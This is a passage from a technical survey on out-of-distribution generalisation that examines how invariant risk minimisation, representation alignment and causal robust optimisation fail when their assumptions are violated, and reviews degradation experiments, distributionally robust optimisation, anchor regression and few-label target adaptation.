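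False invariances can also arise by chance. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A Constrained Bayesian Approach to Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, draw the means of the varying features independently at random for each domain. In high dimensions, the mean vectors of different domains are almost perpendicular, so a classifier built from the sum of the source means works about equally well in every source. With 100 varying features, five sources, and a variance of 1 for both the means and the noise, its error rate is about 4 in a million in each source. In a new domain from the same population, the error rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Sampling domains at random therefore doesn't protect against false invariances when there are only five domains. A moderate amount of data doesn't reveal the problem either, because the number of examples needed to distinguish this classifier's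 feature from a truly invariant one grows at least in proportion to the number of varying features divided by the number of sources.

### Zero penalty without invariance

In the examples so far, more sources or a look at the target would have exposed the violation. But the practical penalty of invariant risk minimisation can be zero in every domain, including the target, for a predictor that isn't invariant. The practical version multiplies the predictor's output by a single number, fixed at 1, and penalises the squared slope of the risk with respect to that number. It doesn't test whether a different head would do better in some domain.

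*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows what this misses, using the two-bit version of Colored MNIST with less label noise. Shape now disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every domain, and colour disagrees at a rate $b$ that varies. Labels are 1 or −1 and the loss is half the squared error. Consider predictors that output $u$ towards the shape's label when shape and colour agree, and $v$ towards it when they disagree. The slope is zero when

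$$(0.9-0.8b)\,u^2+(0.1+0.8b)\,v^2=(0.9-b)\,u+(b-0.1)\,v.$$

Both sides are linear in $b$, so if the equation holds in two domains it holds in all of them, and adding more sources never rules out a solution. The solutions include the truly invariant predictor, $u=v=0.8$, and the useless $u=v=0$. They also include $u=0.956$, $v=0.294$ and the same pair swapped, both of which depend on colour. Extra sources can still change which solution has the lowest source loss. The truly invariant predictor has the lowest loss only if the average of $b$ across the sources is between 0.29 and 0.71.

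| Predictor | Loss at $b=0.20$ (source) | Loss at $b=0.25$ (source) | Loss at $b=0.90$ (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Truly invariant | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Lowest source loss with zero penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Increasing the penalty weight moves the solution smoothly from the first row to the last, which increases the target loss. Measuring η directly would have revealed the risk. Given both bits, the label probabilities differ by up to 0.06 between the sources and by up to 0.47 between the sources and the target, yet the penalty is zero throughout.

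Only the predictors' confidence is damaged, because all three follow the shape bit and so have an error rate of 10% in every domain. In the paper's experiments on the corresponding images, networks trained with the penalised method did about as well in the target as those trained with ERM. A designer who needs calibrated probabilities should worry about this example more than one who only counts errors.

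Enforcing the practical constraint exactly on real samples causes the opposite problem. With 25% shape noise and colour disagreement rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in three sources, the method finds the shape predictor, whose loss is 0.375. Shifting the rates by at most 0.005, about as much as finite sampling would, leaves only the useless predictor, whose loss is 0.5. The loss jumps because the constraint must hold exactly, and a finite penalty weight avoids this.

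### Aligned representations and label proportions

Many methods measure invariance by whether the representation has the same overall distribution in each domain. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how this can fail. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. A classifier that gives label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no errors in either domain. If a representation adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs, both distributions become uniform between 0 and 1, but the label rules become opposites. The source and target error rates of any classifier using this representation then sum to 1, so a classifier that is perfect in the source is always wrong in the target.

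Alignment created the label-rule change in this example. When label proportions differ, some error is unavoidable however the alignment works. Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound for two classes, which Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extended to any number:

$$e_S+e_T\ \ge\ \tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{D_Y}-\sqrt{D_Z}\Big)^2\quad\text{if } D_Y\ge D_Z.$$

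Here $D_Y$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two domains' label proportions, and $D_Z$ is the same divergence between their representations. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1 bit. If 10% of patients are ill in the source and 50% in the target, $D_Y$ is 0.147 bits, so under perfect alignment ($D_Z = 0$) the source and target error rates sum to at least 0.073.

For two classes, a simpler argument gives a much larger lower bound on the error. If the representations have the same distribution in both hospitals, any classifier that uses them diagnoses the same fraction of patients as ill in each. The differences between that fraction and the two true proportions sum to at least 0.40, so the two error rates do too. A classifier with 5% error in the source therefore has at least 35% error in the target. If the distributions differ by a total variation of $t$, the minimum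 sum of the error rates falls only to $0.40-t$.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore propose matching the representations within each label. If the match is exact, a classifier that misclassifies at most 8% of each class in the source misclassifies at most 8% of the target, whatever the label proportions. If the match is approximate, they bound the difference between the source and target error rates by the sum of two terms. The first is the summed differences in class proportions times the worst source error on any class. The second is $2(k-1)$ times the largest change in how often the classifier mistakes one given class for another, where $k$ is the number of classes. For the two hospitals and a change of 0.02, the bound is $0.8\times0.08+2\times0.02=0.104$.

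This bound worsens in proportion to the violation, so once the measure of violation includes the labels, a small violation again weakens the guarantee only slightly. In domain generalisation, designers can match distributions within each label across the source domains, but they must still assume that the match extends to the target domain.

### Effects that cancel in every source

A false invariance can hold in any number of sources if they all share a coincidence. Parulekar and colleagues give a linear example in which every noise term $n_i$ has variance 1:

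$$X_1=n_1,\quad X_2=X_1+n_2,\quad X_3=aX_1+bX_2+n_3,\quad Y=X_2+X_3+n_4.$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ change between domains. Substituting gives $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_1]=(1+a+b)X_1$. If $a=-b$ in every source, the two routes from $X_1$ to $X_3$ cancel, and $X_1$ predicts $Y$ with a coefficient of 1 in all of them. (The paper names $X_2$ as the false invariant, but its coefficient is $1+a/2+b$, which varies even when $a=-b$.) In a target with $a=b=1$, the correct coefficient on $X_1$ is 3. The mean squared error of the source rule is then 10, compared with 6 for the best rule based on $X_1$ and 1 for the best rule based on the true causes, $X_2$ and $X_3$.

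A method that chooses the invariant representation with the lowest source risk would avoid this failure if the data included both $X_2$ and $X_3$, since their error is 1 in the sources too. The danger is greater when one of them is missing.

People produce exact cancellations on purpose, as when doctors choose a dose to offset the severity of a disease. Severity may then seem unrelated to the outcome in every hospital that follows the same protocol, but the relation appears where the drug is unavailable. Parulekar and colleagues also point to earlier work showing that near-cancellations make up a large part of the space of linear models, so limited data often can't distinguish them from real independence. This is another reason their guarantee covers most domains rather than all of them.

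### Conditions under which invariant methods succeed

The counterexamples leave room for positive results. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that the exact method minimises worst-case risk over all domains that share one label rule given some set of features. For cross-entropy they assume that:

- every continuous representation that is invariant across the sources is invariant across all domains;
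- the sources together cover every value of the shared features;
- the representation has more dimensions than those features;
- the features never determine the label with certainty.

The theorem needs no linear or Gaussian model, so it is far more general than the earlier ones. But its first condition rules out by assumption most of the failures described above, and Toyota and Fukumizu say that nobody has found sufficient conditions for it in their setting. The theorem also has no term for approximate invariance, and the predictor built from balls violates exact invariance by so little that it would pass a test for invariance in practice.

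*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* offers one way to justify the first condition when there are finitely many possible inputs. If the probabilities in a domain are an analytic function of some parameter, meaning that a power series describes them locally, then almost any two sources are enough to identify every exact invariance. Continuity alone isn't enough. But the analytic result doesn't extend to approximate invariance. Suppose the probability of label 1 is $0.5+0.4\theta^{10}$ in the domain with parameter θ. This probability changes by only about 2 in a million as θ goes from 0 to 0.3 across the sources, but by 0.4 as θ goes from 0 to 1.

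*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) does give a guarantee that tolerates approximation. For linear models with squared loss, if the average penalty stays below a small limit, the learned weights differ from the ideal ones by at most about the square root of that limit. A limit of 0.0001 allows a difference of about 0.01, so predictions stay close to those of the ideal weights on any target with inputs of bounded size. But each source has to rule out wrong weights in a new direction, by a stated margin, so there must be at least as many sources as input dimensions. For polynomial models of degree $p$, the number of sources needed grows like the $p$-th power of the dimension, so a quadratic model with 100 input dimensions needs on the order of 10,000 sources.

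Adding a constraint on information addresses a different failure. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider labels that the invariant features determine completely, as in most datasets labelled by people. Suppose the label equals a shape bit, and a classifier gives weight 1 to shape and 0.5 to colour. If it makes no errors in any source, it passes the invariance test with error rate as the loss, however many sources there are. But if colour takes the value −2 in the target, the classifier gets images with shape 1 wrong. Penalising the amount of information in the representation removes the unneeded colour term.

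For linear classification, they prove that combining this penalty with invariance succeeds under certain assumptions about which feature values the sources cover. They also prove that no algorithm can succeed if the target's invariant features may fall outside what the sources cover. Linear regression doesn't have this restriction. The information penalty would probably do little to rule out the predictor built from balls, since that predictor's representation contains only the invariant features on all but 4 in a million source points.

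For flexible networks, a small penalty on the source domains still implies nothing about risk on a distant target. Work from 2025 and 2026, including the domain-counting results described earlier, hasn't changed this.

### Warning signs

Any of the following is a reason to distrust a small violation score:

- There are no more sources than features that might vary. Three sources and an image representation with 2,048 coordinates are nowhere near the linear threshold.
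- The score is an average over source inputs, or the square of one. The largest difference in label probability, over groups big enough to estimate it, is more informative.
- The penalty tests only whether rescaling the output would help. Refitting the whole head on each source and comparing the predictions would expose the two-bit failure.
- Risk on a held-out source rises as the penalty weight rises.
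- Resampling the data makes the method select quite different features or collapse to a constant prediction.
- Training matches the overall distribution of the representation although the label proportions differ between domains.
- Every source follows the same protocol for setting one feature in response to another.
- Target inputs, once some arrive, lie further from the nearest source inputs than source inputs usually lie from each other. In the Gaussian example with tripled correlations, the typical distances are about 24 and 14.

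## Experiments that vary the violation

To measure how a trained classifier's risk changes as an assumption becomes less true, experimenters need data in which they can set how far the assumption is violated. The bounds and counterexamples do not show how the risk changes.

### Designing a degradation test

A degradation test has four steps:

1. Build data on which the structural assumption holds exactly, and record the classifier's risk.
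2. Introduce a violation of known size, and repeat for several sizes while changing nothing else.
3. Plot target risk against the violation.
4. Compare the slope with the constant in the bound.

We can work out the result by hand for the label rule in the two-bit version of Colored MNIST. We leave the sources unchanged but flip the target's labels at a rate of 0.25 + η instead of 0.25. We assume that the plausible target set includes colour-swapped copies of the sources, so the best classifier at η = 0 uses only shape and gives probability 0.75 to the label the shape indicates. The table compares the bound for a floor of 0.05 with that classifier's risk. The last column gives the minimax value when the designers know η and the target's flip rate may be anywhere within η of 0.25.

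| η | Bound with floor 0.05 | Classifier trained for η = 0 | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| 0.02 | 0.621 | 0.584 | 0.583 |
| 0.05 | 0.710 | 0.617 | 0.611 |
| 0.10 | 0.857 | 0.672 | 0.647 |

The classifier's risk rises by 1.10 nats per unit of η, while the bound rises by 2.94. The slopes differ only because the bound uses the lowest output allowed for the whole class, whereas this classifier never outputs less than 0.25. With 0.25 as the lowest output, the predicted slope is ln 3, or 1.10, which matches exactly. The comparison in step 4 should therefore use the trained classifier's constants.

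The direction of the change matters as well as its size. If the flip rate falls to 0.20, η is again 0.05, but the classifier's risk drops to 0.507. The experimenter has to search for the worst target at each size of violation, because an arbitrary one may not raise the risk. A measured slope below the predicted constant is consistent with the bound but can't prove it, while a slope above the constant means the theorem is wrong or the data contain another violation.

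The shape of the plot also depends on which risk is plotted. At η = 0.05 the classifier's risk has risen by 0.055 nats, but 0.049 of that is due to noisier labels, which no shape classifier could avoid. The other 0.006 is excess risk from using the wrong probabilities for this target, and it grows about fourfold, to 0.025, at η = 0.10. Jiang and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a model in which a single number gives each domain's position and the label rule shifts in proportion to it. The excess target risk of a rule fixed at one position grows at least as fast as the square of the distance between that position and the target's. A curved plot of excess risk is therefore compatible with a linear bound on total risk.

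Natural variation between domains gives weaker evidence than a controlled violation. On satellite images grouped by year, Jiang and colleagues found that classifiers tended to lose more performance when transferred between years whose images differed more in style. Chen and Xia similarly compared their bound with the error on 120 enzyme families. In both studies the domains may differ in many ways at once, so the results don't show what caused the loss.

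### Reversed colours, PACS and OfficeHome

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim tested causal robust optimisation (CRO) on one dataset that they think fits their assumptions well and two that they think fit approximately. They used DomainBed, a standard test suite for domain generalisation, and held out one domain at a time. For each held-out domain, they tried 20 configurations with three random seeds and chose among them by accuracy on source data kept back from training. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

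| Held-out domain | ERM | CRO |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 90% domain | 71.7 | 72.1 |
| Colored MNIST, 80% domain | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| Colored MNIST, 10% domain | 10.0 | 76.0 |
| PACS, average of four | 85.5 | 84.6 |
| OfficeHome, average of four | 66.5 | 69.3 |

CRO reached 76.0% accuracy in the 10% domain. Thirteen other methods in the comparison reached only about 10% there, which is what a classifier that follows colour would get. Shape alone allows 75%, so CRO recovered essentially all the accuracy that shape can provide.

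It did so even though a classifier that used colour would have been about 85% accurate on the sources, and the selection rule would have ranked it higher. None of the CRO candidates can have relied on colour in the usual way, but some may have used it in reverse, predicting the opposite of the label that colour usually indicates in the sources. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim plot "risk" for many training checkpoints, with values of 0.35 to 0.42 on the sources and 0.22 to 0.30 on the target. The target values match error rates, since 76% accuracy is an error of 0.24. If the source values are error rates too, these checkpoints did worse where colour agreed with the label, so they must have used colour in reverse. That helps in the 10% domain but hurts elsewhere. A checkpoint with 38% error on the sources and 24% on the target would have about 31% error in a domain where colour carries no information,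 compared with 25% for a shape classifier. Testing at several levels of colour agreement would reveal this, but the benchmark has only three.

The result on reversed colours also involves some violation of closure, because no transplant relates the full Colored MNIST domains exactly, as shown earlier. CRO evidently tolerated this violation, but nobody measured how large it was.

On PACS, CRO scored 1.9 percentage points below ERM when paintings were held out, 2.3 points below when sketches were held out, and slightly above it on cartoons and photographs. The sketch result has an uncertainty of 4.2 points, so the average is weak evidence of whether CRO is better or worse than ERM. On OfficeHome, which has pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles, CRO beat ERM on all four domains and had the highest average, 0.6 points above the next method.

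Jalaldoust and Bareinboim attribute the difference between the two benchmarks to the label rule. They think a silhouette that people recognise in a PACS sketch may look like something else in a photograph, whereas OfficeHome's domains differ mainly in style. This is plausible, but PACS's domains also differ mainly in style, and neither benchmark has a measured η. A similar explanation could have been given if CRO had done well on PACS and badly on OfficeHome.

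Different starting weights also complicate the comparison. They copied the baseline figures from DomainBed's 2021 results, but for PACS and OfficeHome they started their own network from weights pretrained with AugMix, a method that mixes altered copies of each image. Better starting weights could account for some or all of the OfficeHome gain. The ordinary ERM phase that begins CRO training would be a fairer baseline because it uses the same network, but their tables don't give its accuracy.

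These experiments don't test the theorem's linear law, because no run varies the displacement ε. The violations in the three datasets are unknown, so comparing the datasets can't give a slope either.

### A plateau and a cliff

One experiment does vary a quantity the theory depends on, the *transplant dimension* $r$, which is the number of hidden types the model allows. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim varied $r$ on Colored MNIST from 1 to 128, the number of coordinates in the representation. In the 10% domain, the error stayed at about 23% for every $r$ up to 113. It had risen sharply by $r = 125$ and was about 90% at $r = 128$. In the other two domains, the error stayed between 28% and 30% for every $r$.

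They explain that a large $r$ leaves too little of the representation for an accurate deduction map. The matrix equations suggest a more specific explanation, which is that the abduction matrices have less room to differ as $r$ grows. Every abduction matrix satisfies $A_s^\top L = I$, so any two of them can differ only in the $128-r$ directions perpendicular to the columns of $L$. There are 15 such directions at $r=113$, three at $r=125$ and none at $r=128$. At $r=128$ all the abduction matrices are therefore equal, so transplants leave every point where it is and the adversary can no longer propose a target with reversed colours. Nothing in training then discourages the learner from using colour, which would explain why the error goes to 90%, the colour classifier's rate, and not to the 50% of random guessing.

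Under the general existence condition, typical matrices with two sources admit a suitable $L$ only if $4r\le128$, that is, $r\le32$. Yet the error is the same at $r=113$, so the failure doesn't occur at that threshold. This may be because the adversary can choose atypical matrices.

This sweep varies the model but not the data, so it doesn't test whether performance degrades gracefully when closure holds only approximately. It does suggest that such a test should cover a wide range of violations, since a sweep that stopped at $r=100$ would have made $r$ seem not to matter. The main results used values of 4, 8 and 16, far from the sharp drop in performance.

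### Mixing two causal structures

The experiments in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* come closer to a controlled violation. Behnam and Wang's method, SaCRL, chooses among three causal structures and their invariance conditions. They tested it on generated data in which features and label influence each other, in proportions set by a mixing coefficient ν. The features cause the label at ν = 0, and the label causes the features at ν = 1. At values in between, none of the three structures is correct. In a second series, they kept ν at 0.50 and made the source domains more alike. Their *diversity* score is low if at least one of three distributions hardly differs between domains: the inputs, the inputs given the label, or the label given the inputs. The table gives percentage accuracy in an unseen domain.

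| ν | Diversity | ERM | SaCRL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 34.4 | 50.2 | 15.8 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 61.2 | 73.9 | 12.7 |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 56.9 | 67.2 | 10.3 |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 53.1 | 59.7 | 6.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 7.0 |

SaCRL beat ERM in every setting and performance never collapsed, which Behnam and Wang call graceful degradation. But ERM has no invariance term to misspecify, and its accuracy still rose from 34.4% to 98.5% as ν went from 0.25 to 0.75. Changing ν evidently changes how hard the whole task is, and this effect is much larger than any difference between the methods.

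In a finer series, SaCRL's accuracy rises steadily with ν, from 59.5% at ν = 0.40 through 72.4% at 0.50 to 87.4% at 0.60. If misspecification were the main influence, accuracy should be lowest near ν = 0.50, where the data are furthest from both pure structures. Behnam and Wang also tested whether the best-fitting invariance condition was violated. The evidence for a violation was weakest at ν = 0.50, with a p-value of 0.181, compared with 0.033 or less at the other four values. So, at least by their test, ν doesn't control the violation in any simple way.

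As ν increases, SaCRL's advantage over ERM shrinks from 15.8 to 1.1 percentage points, but the share of ERM's errors that it removes grows from 24% to 33% and then to 73%.

The experiment does not test degradation, for two reasons. First, neither series includes ν = 0 or ν = 1, so there is no result at zero misspecification from which to measure a decline. Second, the bounds concern a method that relies on a fixed assumption as it becomes less true, but Behnam and Wang ran the methods that commit to one invariance condition at only one setting, ν = 0.50, where the best of them had 66.5% accuracy.

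The diversity series varies how much the source domains differ. Similar sources make it harder to see which features are stable, but a low diversity score doesn't mean that any assumption is false. As the differences between domains shrank, SaCRL lost 16.7 points and ERM lost 11.0. SaCRL's larger loss makes sense because it learns from those differences, but these results aren't evidence about the constant in Behnam and Wang's bound.

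### The effect of model selection

The rule for choosing among trained models can change a result more than the violation does. Suppose a training run on Colored MNIST produces two candidates, one that uses colour and one that uses shape. Choosing by source accuracy selects the colour model, while choosing by target accuracy selects the shape model, so the choice of rule changes the result in the 10% domain by 65 points.

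Behnam and Wang report that they chose the weight of their invariance penalty from four values by target accuracy, which uses labels that domain generalisation doesn't allow. However, they used the same weight, 5.0, for every setting in the table above. Choosing a new weight for each ν would have flattened any degradation curve, because the method would have used target labels to adjust to each violation.

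In their sensitivity analysis, accuracy across the four weights ranged from 46.0% to 50.2% at ν = 0.25 and from 69.0% to 73.9% at ν = 0.50. With the worst weight, SaCRL would still have beaten ERM by 11.6 and 7.8 points respectively, so tuning on the target doesn't explain the advantage, though it may have enlarged it. Some of that increase could be luck, since accuracy at ν = 0.50 had a standard deviation of 4.1 points across five seeds. Even if all four weights were equally good and their errors independent, the best of the four five-seed means would exceed the true accuracy by about 1.9 points on average.

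On Colored MNIST with reversed colours, Behnam and Wang report 45.2% for SaCRL and 27.2% for ERM, even with selection on the target. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim report 10.0% for ERM. This 17-point difference in the baseline makes it unwise to compare their methods across papers. It may come from the selection rule, but the papers also used different networks and amounts of data. The difference is larger on PACS, where ERM has 62.2% accuracy in one paper, with a small frozen network, and 85.5% in the other.

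### Why accuracy does not identify the failed assumption

Suppose a shape classifier was 75% accurate on the sources and is 70% accurate in the target. At least three different failures would produce exactly this drop:

- The target's labels are noisier, with a flip rate of 0.30 instead of 0.25. The label rule has changed, and the images have not.
- Blurred images push one example in ten across the decision boundary. This is displacement, and the label rule is unchanged.
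- The classifier secretly uses colour for one image in 13, and the target reverses the colours. Shape is as reliable as ever, but the learned representation isn't invariant.

Each case calls for a different remedy. Further tests on the target can distinguish them, but more accuracy figures of the same kind can't. Swapping the colours of the test images changes some predictions only in the third case, and sharpening the images restores accuracy only in the second. If neither has that effect, and refitting the head on labelled target data using only shape doesn't help either, noisier labels are the likely cause. Target labels would be missing in a deployment, but benchmarks such as PACS have labels for every domain, so researchers could run these checks after choosing their model.

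On real data, a classifier's performance can also degrade for reasons unrelated to the assumptions, such as too few examples, an adversary that fails to find the worst target, or a game that stops too early. Behnam and Wang's tests on PACS rejected all three of their invariance conditions for every choice of held-out domain, with p-values from 0.008 to 0.037. This shows that some violation exists, but a p-value depends on sample size as well as the size of the violation, so it can't be the horizontal axis in a plot of degradation against violation.

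### The missing experiment

Artificial data would be enough to test approximate closure directly. With three sources and two hidden types, ten coordinates are enough for typical matrices to admit transplants. The experimenter would choose the matrices, draw the first source's points at random, and transplant those points to obtain the other two sources. Closure among the sources would then hold exactly, as the repaired theorem requires, and all the label probabilities would be known.

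To create the targets, the experimenter would transplant the points again and move each by a distance ε of 0, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. In one version the moved points would keep their old label probabilities, and in the other they would take the probabilities the model gives at their new positions. Comparing the two versions would measure the label term missing from the original theorem.

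CRO would train on the sources once per seed, with a linear logit whose Lipschitz constant is 4, a floor of 0.05, and the stopping rule from the earlier paper. At ε = 0.01, the theorem's bound allows the risk to rise by up to 0.20 nats, and the logit-based bound allows up to 0.04. Any risk above the exact minimax value at ε = 0 comes from imperfect training, and the experimenter should record it separately.

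The direction in which points move would greatly affect the risk. Suppose a head correctly gives the more likely label a probability of 0.75 everywhere. Moving every point by 0.01 in the direction that most lowers the probability of its own label raises the risk by 0.015 nats. Moving all the points by the same distance in a single direction, whatever their labels, raises it by at most 0.00015 nats. The experiment should therefore include random directions, the head's weight vector, and a search for the worst direction at each point. On logarithmic axes, a linear law has slope 1 and a square-root law has slope 1/2. Moving all the points in a single direction in this example gives slope 2, because the first-order changes in risk cancel.

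Such small effects are practical to measure only if the moved and unmoved targets use the same examples. Estimating a rise of 0.015 with a standard error of 10% of that rise would take about 200,000 examples in each of two separate test sets. A few dozen are enough if the experimenter compares each example with its own moved copy.

A second series would also break closure among the sources and retrain CRO at every ε. The original theorem is supposed to cover this case, but the arch example shows that the risk can jump, and nobody knows whether ordinary data produce such jumps. With six displacements, three kinds of direction and ten seeds, the series would need 180 training runs. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's search on Colored MNIST took about an hour for the same number of runs.

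## Methods designed for a violation of bounded size

A classifier trained as if its assumption were exact has a guarantee of $V_0+c$, where $c$ is the risk added by the violation. Designers can instead choose a size of violation in advance and train for it. The best worst-case risk is then $V_{\varepsilon,\eta}$, which lies between $V_0$ and $V_0+c$, so this improves the guarantee by at most $c$. The improvement can be tiny, as in the two-bit Colored MNIST example with η = 0.05, where the worst-case risk fell from 0.617 to 0.611 nats. Larger improvements usually require a different assumption, some target data or a different kind of output.

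### Distributionally robust optimisation

*Distributionally robust optimisation* minimises the worst-case risk over a set of distributions around the source data, often all those within a Wasserstein distance $r$. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) also derives the earlier Lipschitz bound on this worst case. The bound is exact for cross-entropy with a linear logit and unchanged labels. In that case the Lipschitz constant is the length of the weight vector, so robust training is ordinary logistic regression with a penalty of $r$ times that length.

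Suppose the only feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 90% of the time. Ordinary training assigns probability 0.9 to the label the feature indicates, and robust training assigns it $0.9-r$. With $r=0.1$, robust training raises the source risk from 0.325 to 0.362 nats but lowers the worst-case risk from 0.545 to 0.500.

Designers may care more about the patients with the highest losses than about the average over all patients. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* extends the bound to measures that focus on those patients. For the average loss among the 10% with the highest losses, the multiplier on $r$ is ten times as large as for the average over all patients.

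For neural networks, the worst case has to be found by a search instead of a formula. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017), training looks for an altered copy of each example that maximises the loss minus a penalty of $k$ times the size of the alteration. The average of these maxima plus $k\rho$ is an upper bound on the worst-case risk for perturbations of size $\rho$. The search is reliable only if $k$ is large, and a large $k$ gives tight bounds only for small $\rho$.

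A Wasserstein ball also ignores structure. If the ball is centred on the 90% domain of two-bit Colored MNIST and flipping either bit counts as a distance of 1, its radius must be at least 0.8 to include the 10% domain. But a distribution in which both bits are useless is only 0.65 away, because reaching it takes flipping colour on 40% of images and shape on 25%. The minimax value over the ball is therefore 0.693 nats, the same as a coin toss, while closure under colour swaps gives 0.562 nats.

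### Anchor regression

If the sources show which way domains tend to differ, designers can protect against larger shifts in those directions only. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, do this for linear prediction of a numerical outcome. An *anchor* is a variable, such as the hospital, that affects the data but that nothing else in the model affects. The method splits the prediction error into the part that the anchor predicts linearly and the remainder, and minimises

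$$\mathbb{E}[\text{remainder}^2]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\text{anchor part}^2].$$

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares. As γ grows, the method approaches instrumental-variables regression, which uses only the variation in the features that comes from the anchor. Under suitable assumptions, that limit gives the causal coefficients.

For example, let a patient's drug dose be $X=A+H$, where $A$ is the hospital's prescribing habit and $H$ is the patient's unobserved severity, with mean 0 and variance 1. Side effects are $Y=X+H$. The two source hospitals have habits of +1 and −1. If the prediction is $bX$, the error is

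$$Y-bX=(1-b)A+(2-b)H,$$

so the method minimises $(2-b)^2+\gamma(1-b)^2$, and the solution is $b=(2+\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$. The table gives the mean squared error at hospitals with different habits $a$.

| γ | $b$ | Sources ($a=\pm1$) | $a=\pm2$ | $a=\pm3$ | $a=\pm10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least squares) | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 25.25 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 4.64 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.81 |
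| ∞ (causal) | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Choosing a finite γ minimises the worst-case error over hospitals with $a^2\le\gamma$. That worst-case error is $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$, which stays below 1 however large γ is. With γ = 9, the error at a hospital with $a=10$ is 1.81, which is above the planned maximum of 0.9 but far below the 25.25 of least squares.

*Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) interprets γ as a multiple of the variation seen between sources. It suggests either choosing γ based on the size of shift one wants to guard against, or holding out each source in turn and picking the γ whose worst result across the held-out sources is best. The second approach can't protect against shifts larger than any among the sources.

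*Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) explains that the guarantee covers only shifts in the same directions as the anchor's effect. Suppose the target hospital has an average prescribing habit ($a=0$) but its patients' mean severity is 2 instead of 0. The causal predictor then has an error of 5, compared with 1.25 for least squares, because its protection against shifts in prescribing habit makes it more sensitive to shifts in severity.

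### Using a few labelled target examples

With some labelled target data, designers no longer have to trust a single invariance assumption. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study linear regression with many source examples and $n$ labelled target examples. They start with a list of feature sets that might be invariant and train one candidate model on the source data for each set. Their procedure has three steps:

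1. Fit a model to half the target data alone, and discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from it. If none survives, use the target-only model.
2. Combine the surviving candidates into a weighted average using the other half of the target data.
3. Discard candidates that are too far from the average, and repeat until nothing changes.

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the result's excess risk is at most the smaller of

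$$C\,\frac{d+\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad e^*+\Delta_{\max}+3r.$$

The first quantity is the usual rate for a target-only model with $d$ features, so a wrong invariance assumption does limited harm. The second is the sum of the best candidate's excess risk $e^*$, the largest gap between that candidate and one the procedure can't yet reject, and an error $r$ from finite source data.

Combining candidates matters when the list is long. With 512 candidates and 100 target examples, and ignoring constants, picking the candidate with the lowest target error gives a penalty of order $\sqrt{\ln 512/100}$, or 0.25. A good average of the candidates reduces this to order $\ln 512/100$, or 0.06.

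Their main example has two causes of the outcome and two symptoms. Both causes and one symptom shift by $t$ in the target. A model that uses only the causes has a risk of 1 for every $t$, and adding the stable symptom lowers it to 1/2. The model with all four features has a risk of $1/3+t^2/9$, so it is the best of the three until $t$ reaches about 1.22. Its risk is 0.44 at $t=1$ and 1.33 at $t=3$.

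Choosing between two candidates takes on the order of $1/\Delta$ target labels, where Δ is the difference between their risks. For the four-feature model and the best invariant one, $1/\Delta$ is about 1 at $t=3$, 18 at $t=1$ and 150 at $t=1.2$. Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this dependence. The choice takes many labels only when Δ is small, and then picking the wrong candidate adds little to the risk. When the shift is large, a few labels are enough. In Colored MNIST, with ten labelled images from the 10% domain, the colour classifier has less than a one in a thousand chance of making no more errors than the shape classifier.

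The theorem requires more labels than this suggests, at least on the order of $d\ln d$ whatever the size of the shift. The simulations used only four or eight labels and fitted the target-only model on half of them. With four labels, the procedure fitted four coefficients to two examples, so the theorem doesn't explain its results. At medium shifts, its risk with four labels exceeded 1/2, the risk of the best invariant model. Using eight labels reduced the excess considerably.

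Kostin and colleagues also used sensor readings from a *light tunnel*, a physical device with a known causal structure. In a strongly shifted domain, the pooled source model had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and then invariant causal prediction. Their procedure had a low error even with few labels. In data on ten genes, invariant causal prediction accepted no feature set, so they used all 512 subsets as candidates. In these experiments they set the procedure's two thresholds by a rule of thumb that may not meet the theorem's conditions. Extending the result beyond linear regression remains an open problem, so it can guide strategy for classifiers but does not yet give them a usable bound.

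### Letting the label rule vary

LADDER, a method by Jiang and colleagues, allows the label rule to vary between domains but assumes that domains with similar *style*, such as similar lighting and background, have similar rules. Formally, the distance between two domains' rules is at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between their style distributions.

LADDER learns one set of features for predicting labels and another for describing style, then trains a separate classifier for each source using only the label features. Given unlabelled target inputs, it finds the sources with the most similar style and averages their classifiers' logits, with weights that fall exponentially with distance in style.

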